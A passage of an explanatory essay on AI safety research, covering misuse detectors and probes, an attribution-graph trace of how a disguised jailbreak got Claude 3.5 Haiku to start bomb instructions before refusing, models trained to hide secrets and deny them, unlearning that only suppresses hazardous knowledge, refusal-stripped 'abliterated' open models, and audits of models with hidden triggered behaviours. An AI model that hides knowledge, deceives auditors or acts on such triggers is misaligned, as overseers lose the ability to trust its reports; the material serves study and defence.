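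Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on Mistral 7B with 100 conversations for each kind of misuse and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The table gives averages over the nine kinds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse a detector catches and the share of harmless conversations it lets through.

| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
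|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | Under 1% |
| Activation classifier for whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (text filter) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| Conditional steering | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

These figures imply that GAVEL missed about 8% of the misuse and the ordinary activation classifier about 9%. Splitting the misuse into elements therefore barely changed how much the detector caught, but it removed most of the false alarms. For phishing alone, the ordinary classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. Conditional steering, the method of Lee and colleagues, did poorly here. It had left nearly all everyday instructions alone in their own test, but the harmless conversations in this test were on sensitive subjects.

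GAVEL had an easier task than a live monitor would, because the researchers wrote its rules for these nine kinds of misuse, and GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the test conversations. On outside datasets, it flagged 0.8% of conversations in DialogueSum but 8.8% in UltraChat, a large set of general chatbot dialogues. The UltraChat rate is more than 150 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system with a probe would have refused. The broadest rules may be partly responsible. For example, the election rule as written also covers a school essay about voting. GAVEL also keeps one record for the whole conversation, so two unrelated passages can together satisfy a rule.

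GAVEL's elements still worked well when the wording changed. Its training texts were in English, but it caught 86% to 98% of cases for the four kinds of misuse that the researchers also tested in Spanish and Mandarin. When they disguised the misuse, GAVEL still caught more than 85% of every kind, while GPT-4 reading the text caught as little as 12% of one kind. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time Mistral needed for each token.

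Nobody has yet shown how well the system works against attackers who try to get the harmful answer without activating the elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues think this would be difficult, since a scam that depends on threats does not work without them. The argument is convincing for scams but less so for weapons, because an explanation of how to make a nerve agent need not involve threats, false trust or other suspicious behaviour, and most of its topics also come up in chemistry lessons.

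GAVEL partly addresses the objection to probes, because a person can read a rule and disagree with it. But each element of a rule is still detected by a trained classifier. The researchers named one element "threatening" because that is what they wanted its classifier to detect, but the classifier could have learned to respond to angry wording instead. The rule also explains only why the system raised a flag, not how the model came to write the answer.

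### Neurons as detectors without labels

The model's own neurons might serve as detectors without further training. A neuron in the part of a layer that processes each token separately computes one number, n, and adds n · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers. The neuron therefore always pushes in the same direction or its opposite, by an amount that depends on n. If a neuron becomes active mainly on text about explosives, a monitor could detect such text by reading n.

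Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions of them, and their contribution to the model's output. This meant nobody had to label examples of harm. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

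So when a developer has labels, the trained classifier is still better. Neurons could be useful in the first hours after a new danger appears, before anyone has collected examples. This advantage is probably small for a company like Anthropic, which can have a model generate the examples. It may matter more to smaller developers, or to anyone who wants to check whether a trained probe misses something.

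### Tracing a jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku

None of these detectors shows why a jailbreak works. The best-known attempt to find out is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers to particular prompts.

The researchers first replaced part of the model with a network trained to reproduce what the model's neurons do, using 30 million features that people can often interpret. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they added terms to correct its errors. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and removed the minor contributions. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps that seem to have led from the prompt to the answer.

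For example, Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it against the real one. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Haiku to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

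They used the same approach on a jailbreak that disguised the subject of the request and got Haiku to begin explaining how to make a bomb. Haiku wrote the word "bomb" and one sentence of instructions, then refused to continue.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku did not recognise the request as harmful when it read the prompt. It followed the instructions and produced the dangerous word without first representing what the word meant. Its features for harmful requests became active only after the word was in the answer, and even then only weakly. By that time Haiku had started to comply, and other features, which are useful in almost every other conversation, were pushing it to keep the sentence grammatical and consistent with what it had already written. These features outweighed the signs of danger until the sentence was complete. Haiku could then change course in a new sentence,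 and by then features for ethics and dangerous information were active enough to produce a refusal.

To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the features that favoured grammar and consistency, and Haiku refused earlier. This is good evidence that those features helped delay the refusal, because the test changed the real model's output, but it doesn't show that they were the only cause.

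The case weakens the main argument for the strong reading, which is that producing a harmful answer might always leave a trace in the model's activations. Haiku began a harmful answer before it had recognised the subject. Even a good monitor would have found little if it read only the prompt's activations. One that kept reading during the answer would have had something to detect once the word appeared, but so would a text filter.

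A probe could have shown the harm signal rising while Haiku kept writing, but not why it kept writing. The trace showed that this was partly due to the pull towards finishing a sentence, so one possible fix is to train models to stop mid-sentence. Circuit breakers already have a similar effect. Other jailbreaks may succeed for other reasons, and developers would have to trace them separately.

### What a guarantee would require

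Suppose a developer wanted to prove that no jailbreak could get past a monitor. In symbols, the claim is that for every possible prompt x,

if H(x) = 1, then D(x) = 1,

where H(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x would be harmful and D(x) is 1 if the monitor flags the exchange before the harmful part reaches the user. Testing cannot establish this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens, so the developer would need to argue from how the model works.

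That argument would first require a complete list of the features that can contribute to a harmful answer. If the model could write the same instructions using features missing from the list, an attacker might find a prompt that activates those instead. Amodei put the number of features found at some 30 million and the number of concepts in a model at a billion or more, so by his figures researchers had found at most about 3%. A developer needs only the features that matter for harm, but can't know whether the 3% includes all of them.

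The number of features is also a weak measure of progress. Researchers set the maximum before training, so the 30 million in the replacement for Haiku is the size of the tool, and we can infer little from it about how many concepts Haiku has. The usual overall quality scores don't establish whether the features reflect something the model has learned, either. Sparse autoencoders can find seemingly interpretable features even in networks with random weights.

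The developer would then have to show that the circuits connecting these features faithfully describe the real model. Attribution graphs are still far from that standard. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs' correction terms have no interpretation. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. An attack could exploit any of these unexplained parts.

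Suppression tests can confirm part of a graph, but they can't rule out a mechanism that is missing from it. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that some of the indirect steps in a graph may not exist in the real model. They therefore give most weight to how suppression changes the model's output, as it did in the jailbreak test.

Even a faithful graph applies to only one prompt. To cover all prompts, someone would have to prove mathematically that the relevant circuits always behave the same way, including on text no one would ordinarily write. The proof would also need an exact definition of H, the function that specifies what counts as harmful. In much of cybersecurity and biology, people disagree about what is harmful, and the answer can depend on who is asking. A developer could avoid part of this problem by forbidding only a narrow set of facts, but the proof would then cover only those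 facts.

None of this proves that such a guarantee is impossible, but it would require advances in all these areas, which the better detectors of 2026 do not provide. Halving a probe's miss rate improves the defence on the weak reading without bringing a proof over all prompts any closer.

### How research priorities changed

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team shifted over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now works directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI goes well, picks those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. János Kramár and Josh Engels, who co-wrote the post, went on to lead the study of probes for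 Gemini. Those probes are useful in practice but explain little about the model.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had long been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has given more attention to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

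One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developing and deploying monitors that read activations is becoming more urgent. Another reason is that Claude and other models have taken harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know what the models were representing at the time.

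This is a strong endorsement of reading internals, but for purposes closer to the weak reading. The new priorities mainly concern misconduct by the model itself, although the same tools could help against jailbreaks. They fit Amodei's more modest goal, a diagnostic tool that finds most problems, better than the goal of blocking every jailbreak. The change does not show that full understanding is out of reach, since teams may put off a goal because it is slow as well as because they doubt it. But two of the teams best placed to attempt a guarantee are putting much of their effort elsewhere.

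### Are neurons already readable?

While these teams turned to nearer goals, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that understanding whole models may be much easier than the field had assumed. Most researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

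In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. On this account, a neuron that seems to mix concepts at random has usually grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the neuron's responses look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the steps in between.

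In estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, because the two can mean different things. About 90% of these "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary checks, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

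Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

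Telling harmful text from random text is an easy test for a jailbreak detector. A description such as "explosives" would be enough to separate a passage about bombs from a cake recipe, but a safeguard has to distinguish an attack from a safety manual. Schwarz's probes had trouble with that kind of distinction.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap, supports part of Goodfire's case. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a single fact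 can depend on many readable parts.

On November 28, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers tested 23 open models instead of one, measuring how many of each model's neurons they had to keep on each token so that the loss rose by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families where the researchers made this comparison, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

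The reply also questions how Tigges and colleagues counted neurons. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons and to one shared group, but they removed neurons only from the specialised groups. If you include the shared group, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. So the activity is still sparse, but less so than Tigges and colleagues reported.

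This does not refute Cammarata's central claim, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on one token even if each has a single clear function. The group plans a separate study to test the 90% figure. For now, the evidence that most strongly active neurons are readable looks fairly good, but the evidence that whole computations are simple is much weaker.

If Goodfire is right, a guarantee would become easier in one respect, because researchers could know when their list was complete. Anyone with the weights can count a model's neurons, but nobody knows how many features it has. Researchers would still need to understand how the neurons interact with each other and with attention. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons in the Gemma example were not understood, about 8,600 would be unexplained on every token. The weak activations that researchers set aside could also matter. A 2.9% rise in loss is an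 average over ordinary text, while a jailbreak is an unusual prompt that an attacker may have chosen because the model handles it unusually.

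## Finding out what dangerous knowledge a model holds

Amodei also hoped that looking inside a model would reveal what dangerous knowledge it has. Nobody can yet fully explain a model, so researchers ask narrower questions, such as whether it can still pass a fixed test about hacking after training meant to remove that knowledge. Developers need the answers to decide how strong a model's safeguards have to be and to check whether an attempt to remove knowledge has worked.

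### Knowing, using and saying

To answer a dangerous question correctly, a model must have learned the relevant facts, be able to apply them to the problem, and give the answer rather than withhold it. Suppose a tester shows a model some code and asks which of four flaws an attacker could exploit, and the model picks the wrong one. Its training data may never have covered that kind of flaw. It may be able to explain the flaw in general terms but fail to identify it in unfamiliar code. Or it may identify the flaw but give a different answer because of its safety training.

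These failures produce the same score but pose different security risks. If the model is merely unwilling to answer, a jailbreak can get the answer. If it can't apply what it knows, a user may get further by giving it better tools or more time to reason. If it lacks the knowledge, there is nothing to extract, but a user can still put the facts into the prompt.

A developer therefore learns much more from a detailed correct answer than from a wrong one. A model needs the knowledge, the ability and the willingness to give a detailed correct answer, so a wrong answer shows only that at least one of these was missing.

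### What the WMDP benchmark measures

The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy because they test knowledge related to weapons and attacks without asking for instructions. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

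s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

WMDP also includes text for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Some of the text covers what the model should forget, and the rest covers what it should keep. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce random activations on text to be forgotten while keeping its activations on other text unchanged. Circuit breakers work in a similar way.

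In *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues used RMU on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 58.6% to 31.5%. By the formula, the share of answers it knew fell from 45% to 9%. Its score on harmless questions about history, geography, ageing and computer science rose slightly, from 57.1% to 58.3%.

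But the formula assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses and that a model with the knowledge answers correctly. The second assumption failed badly in the same study, when the researchers also tried a method that leaves the weights untouched. While the model ran, software monitored ten features linked to dangerous biology, and when one became active, it forced another feature to an extreme value. The score fell to 27.2%, the lowest in the study and barely distinguishable from guessing on a test of 1,273 questions. All the knowledge was still in the weights, and anyone who had them could run the model without the extra software.

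The harmless questions have weaknesses too. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post from November 2026, that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model can still pick the right letter in a geography test even if its essays have become worse. Few of the harmless questions in Khoriaty and colleagues' test concerned biology, so the scores are also weak evidence of whether the methods damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, the subject most at risk.

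### Looking past the answer

A multiple-choice test usually records which letter the model prefers. A more informative test removes the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer. For an answer a with tokens t₁ to tₙ and a question q,

log P(a | q) = log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so testers often divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens. Suppose that after unlearning, a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of about 25%. It might still give the text of the right answer a probability of one in a thousand and the text of each wrong answer one in twenty thousand. The model would hardly ever write the right answer unprompted, but that answer is still 20 times as likely as each wrong one.

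This test depends on the model's output probabilities, and training can distort those as well. The logit lens looks further back. It applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to the activations of an earlier layer, as Nikolenko and colleagues did to measure entropy:

p_l = softmax(W · norm(a_l)),

where a_l is the list of activations after layer l, norm rescales the list, W is the model's own table for turning activations into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An auditor is less interested in the entropy than in which words become likely.

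*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used the logit lens on models trained for a guessing game, where they give hints about a secret word without writing it. While one model was giving hints about "smile", the probability of that word peaked clearly around layers 30 to 37, although the word never appeared in the output.

### Models that put activations into words

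The logit lens produces a list of likely words, which is useful when the secret is a single word but much less so when it is a procedure or a chain of reasoning. Some researchers therefore train language models to describe activations in sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question about them, such as whether the model is following a hidden instruction. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer, for example because they wrote the model's instructions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) found that oracles trained on a variety of tasks also worked in unfamiliar settings, and that they matched or outperformed the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. However, an auditor looking for unknown knowledge has to trust the oracle on a kind of case that no one could include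 in its training.

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, published in May 2026, don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One, which we can call V, turns a list of activations into a short text. The other, R, sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training minimises the average of

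|a − R(V(a))|²,

so V has to put into words whatever R needs to get close to the original numbers. If V wrote only "a text about history", R could not tell which of many possible lists to produce, and a more specific description would earn a better result. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of |a − R(V(a))|²) / (average of |a − ā|²),

where ā is the average list of activations. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that R does no better than always producing the average. Both copies first practise on summaries of text, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. After the main training, it reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

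This objective doesn't force the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to the cause, which nobody had known to look for. In some training examples, someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in another language.

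The descriptions also contain false details, which the researchers call confabulation. For a text that mentions a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The descriptions are therefore good enough for generating ideas to check, but false details are a more serious problem in an audit of dangerous knowledge, which depends on the details. If a description mentions a particular chemical, the audited model may have represented that chemical, or V may have added it from its own knowledge, since V started as a copy of the same model.

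All these tools also read activations, which reflect what the model is processing at the time. Knowledge that a prompt does not elicit may leave no trace in them, even if the weights contain a lot of it.

### Recovering a secret that a model was trained to hide

To find out how well such tools work, researchers need models with known secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

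- A model that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never reveals it.
- A model that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but will not say what the instruction is.
- A model that answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies having this information.

A smaller language model served as the auditor. In each trial, it received one prompt and the audited model's reply, and tried to guess the secret. The researchers compared its success with and without extra evidence. Some of this evidence came from internal methods, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, and the rest came from behavioural methods, which involve only prompting the audited model and reading its replies.

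An autoencoder can have hundreds of active features on a short prompt, most of them uninformative, so the researchers ranked each feature f by

score(f) = (average activation of f on the prompt) × log(1/d_f),

where d_f is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 4 that is active on half of all text scores 2.8. One with an average activation of only 2 that is active on a thousandth of all text scores 13.8. This moves features for things like punctuation down the list.

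The table shows the auditor's success in ordinary conversations, where the model was doing its usual task, such as giving hints, and in conversations where the prompt tried to make the model reveal its secret directly. Each column with extra evidence gives the result of the best method for that row. For the encoded instruction, the figure is a rating of how closely the best of five guesses matched the real instruction.

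| Secret | Ordinary: reply only | Ordinary: with internal method | Direct: reply only | Direct: with internal method | Direct: with behavioural method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 42.1% | 85.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Encoded instruction | 23.7% | 48.8% | 13.4% | 52.2% | 96.8% |
| User's gender | 51.8% | 85.4% | 50.5% | 87.0% | 97.7% |

The internal methods clearly detected something the models had learned from the training that gave them their secrets. When Cywiński and colleagues took the same kind of evidence from the original models, before that training, it mostly failed to help the auditor and often misled it. But on direct questions, behavioural methods did better than internal ones for all three secrets, and by a wide margin for the encoded instruction.

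The gap is larger in practice because an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which internal method to trust. A single behavioural method gave the best result in all three rows, while the best internal method changed from row to row. Descriptions of autoencoder features, for example, raised the success rate for gender to 87.0% but barely helped with the secret word.

Internal methods did worst on direct questions about the secret word, probably because the model can refuse to answer without representing the word. It has to represent the word to give a good hint, and internal methods doubled the auditor's success on hints. An auditor who wants to read knowledge from activations should therefore give the model a task that requires that knowledge, though a model with thorough refusal training may decline the task.

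The behavioural methods also mostly failed to recover the secret word. The researchers traced this to the training, which had strongly suppressed one English word. A variation on the same methods recovered the secret word far more often.

An earlier draft of the study made the internal methods look much better on the secret word. The researchers had trained that model only on conversations related to its secret, which biased its activations towards the secret even when it was doing something else. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the effect shrank. Other tests of auditing tools could have the same flaw, because most use models that researchers taught a secret through brief, narrow training. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets a model picks up during ordinary training could be spread more widely through it and be harder to read.

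### Unlearned models that still have the answers

Shone and Dunlap, whose work on neurons as detectors of harmful text also dates from November 2026, used some of these ideas to check whether unlearning removes knowledge. They examined public models that had undergone unlearning with WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the detailed figures.

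The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

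A model might rank some right answers first just because they are worded more plausibly than the wrong ones, so this result alone isn't conclusive. Experiments on the models' neurons give stronger evidence. In several models, the researchers restored only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to how they had worked before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers moved back to first place.

Those few dozen neurons seem more likely to have held a mechanism that blocked the answers than the missing facts themselves, so the researchers probably did not put the knowledge back. In the experiments that showed how widely facts are spread, making a model lose a single fact required removing between 44 and 273 neurons in 15 of 18 cases. A few dozen neurons therefore seem unlikely to store the answers to many different questions.

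According to 新智元, the unlearned models hid their knowledge in two main ways:

- **Disruption on the topic.** Text about cybersecurity acts like a hidden trigger. When the model reads it, something disturbs the rest of the computation, and the answer comes out wrong. RMU aims for a similar effect by design.
- **Suppression near the output.** The model works out the answer in its middle layers, and later layers push it down just before the model would write it.

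The unlearning methods that looked most successful on the ordinary WMDP test relied on disruption, so a developer who chose a method by its score could pick one that hides knowledge especially well.

For two of the methods, the researchers reversed a single shift that unlearning had caused in the activations. This raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If the researchers counted the same questions in both tests, these models were among the nine that had seemed to pass the comparison of full answers, because their starting shares were below one half. More than 14 models would then have kept their knowledge.

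Another experiment suggests what real forgetting might look like. When the researchers interfered with the neurons a model uses to retrieve the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. With one fact missing, the model gave an answer that fitted the rest of its knowledge. In most of the unlearned models, by contrast, the original answer still ranked first for most questions.

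The study doesn't show that a user could get working attacks out of these models. Planning an attack takes much more than ranking the right answer above three wrong ones. But unlearning is supposed to protect against people who try to recover a model's knowledge, and these models still held the knowledge such people would start from.

### Earlier signs, and a stricter test

Other researchers had found similar problems without reading models' internals. In October 2024, as 新智元 recounts, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. They then tested the models on other facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Retraining on the first set could not have restored the other facts if unlearning had removed them.

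In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 200 invented authors, so that they knew exactly what their model had learned and from where. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on all 200 and then had it unlearn two. Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 on a measure of how closely the model resembles one that never read about those two authors. Yet adversarial questions recovered information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages succeeded in only 2.95% of attempts, so an auditor who tried only those would have concluded that the facts were gone. Gupta and colleagues counted partial answers as successes, and people who checked ten of the automatic judgements agreed with only seven. Even so, the success rates with and without unlearning are too close to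 suggest that the model had lost much of the information.

All this work lacks an ideal reference, a model trained from scratch without the material, because training one is far too expensive for a large model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) avoids the problem by testing an unlearning method on a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose original training data included deliberately planted random noise, which no model could have learned from anywhere else. The researchers compute a statistic z that follows the standard normal distribution for a model never trained on the noise, so z would exceed 1.64 only 5% of the time. Training on the noise makes the average z positive, and successful unlearning should bring it back to zero.

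This test is much cleaner than WMDP because researchers can calculate the range of scores that a model without the knowledge would get. But it works only for material they planted themselves. Even if it shows that an unlearning method erases random noise, a developer would still have to assume that the method also erases virology, which is connected to thousands of other things the model has learned.

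### Leaving the knowledge out

If knowledge is so hard to remove after training, developers could try to keep it out from the start, most directly by filtering the training data. A model that has never read about a subject has no suppressed answers to recover. Anthropic has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

However, filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer advanced virology to verified laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models, and training a leading model is very expensive. Four sensitive subjects give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and each would need its own training run.

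Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic in 2026. The method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into groups, or modules, with one for each sensitive subject. During training, the text determines which weights may change. If G stands for the general weights, Mᵢ for the module on subject i and L for the prediction error, then a text on subject i leads to the changes

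ΔMᵢ = −η ∂L/∂Mᵢ, ΔG = 0, and ΔMⱼ = 0 for every other module j,

where η sets the size of each step. The model can use everything it has learned to predict a text about virology, but only the virology module learns from it. What is specific to virology therefore collects in that module. After training, a developer can delete the module or leave it in for trusted users, so a single training run yields all 16 combinations.

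Anthropic reports three sets of experiments. In the first, researchers could remove any chosen topic from a small model trained on children's stories, and the model then performed almost exactly like one trained without that topic. In the second, a larger model trained on web text, code and scientific papers had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering did and left general performance intact. In the third, the researchers trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the difference between keeping a module and deleting it grew with model size.

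The most important result for security is that GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a conventionally unlearned model quickly recovered the harmful knowledge. The researchers tested this by training the models on a small amount of harmful material, as an attacker might. The quick recovery fits the findings of Deeb and Roger and of Shone and Dunlap, since a model that only suppresses its knowledge needs very little training to stop suppressing it. Recovering the knowledge also became relatively harder in the larger GRAM models.

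These results are preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Leading models have far more than 5 billion parameters. The researchers scored the models by how well they predict text, but a model that predicts virology papers badly might still give useful help by reasoning from general biology.

GRAM and filtering also both depend on someone deciding which texts belong to a sensitive subject, and a dangerous fact in an unlabeled text will end up in the general weights. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. The neuron that contributes "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel is a small example. Vaccine research and pathogen design probably overlap much more, and a developer who removed all the shared knowledge would also remove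 much of what makes the model valuable to medicine.

### When anyone can download the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tolerate some dangerous knowledge in it, because the company can use probes, text filters and account monitoring to guard against misuse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these safeguards.

Many people already use models without safeguards. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. According to Harabor and colleagues, some of these have millions of downloads. Refusal training therefore gives an open model little lasting protection, and the evidence suggests that unlearning gives only somewhat more.

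For open models, the contents of the weights matter most. A developer could publish a GRAM model without its sensitive modules and keep those for verified users. Anyone could still train the published model further on virology, so it would not be permanently safe. But attackers would have to find suitable texts and pay for the training, and those who can assemble a good collection of dangerous texts already have much of the knowledge. A company like Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, would benefit less. Thieves who copied a version of Fable without the hacking module would not get Mythos's abilities, but they might also steal the module if it were stored on the same computers.

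Open release also makes mistakes permanent. A company can repair a gap in its filter the same day researchers find it, but if they find that a published model still has the knowledge its developer tried to erase, people will already have copies. Developers therefore have to check for hidden knowledge before release, and they should compare full answers and attempt relearning as well as measure a WMDP score. The only offsetting benefit is that outsiders can run these checks too, as Shone and Dunlap did with their 23 public models.

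### Searching without a question

These tests cover only the knowledge that somebody thought to ask about, so a model that passes all of them could still hold other dangerous knowledge. WMDP covers the 3,668 questions its designers wrote, GRAM covers the subjects a developer chose before training, and an activation oracle answers the questions an auditor asks it.

Another experiment by Shone and Dunlap comes closest to an open-ended search. They compare the neurons of a retrained model with those of the original. An auditor does not have to guess the topic in advance, because the neurons that changed most point towards whatever the retraining added. In their test, as 新智元 describes it, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 68 retrained models, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour. It examined each of those 58 three times without knowing what the training had involved. It identified the hidden behaviour 40%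 of the time with only the models' outputs, 61% when it could also steer a model along the direction in which retraining had changed it most, and 75% when it had the neuron readings as well.

One of the models would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. But most of the hidden behaviours came from narrow retraining, which may have made them unusually easy to read, as happened in the first draft of Cywiński and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged whether the answers were right.

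Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar success with descriptions of a model's activations. Auditing agents that could read these descriptions were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the behaviour.

Neither approach is easy to apply to dangerous knowledge. Comparing neurons requires an earlier version of the model that lacks the knowledge the auditor is looking for. A model learns most of its chemistry and biology during its original training, from the same text as everything else it learns, so there is no suitable earlier version. Activation descriptions don't require one, but they cover only the prompts an auditor runs.

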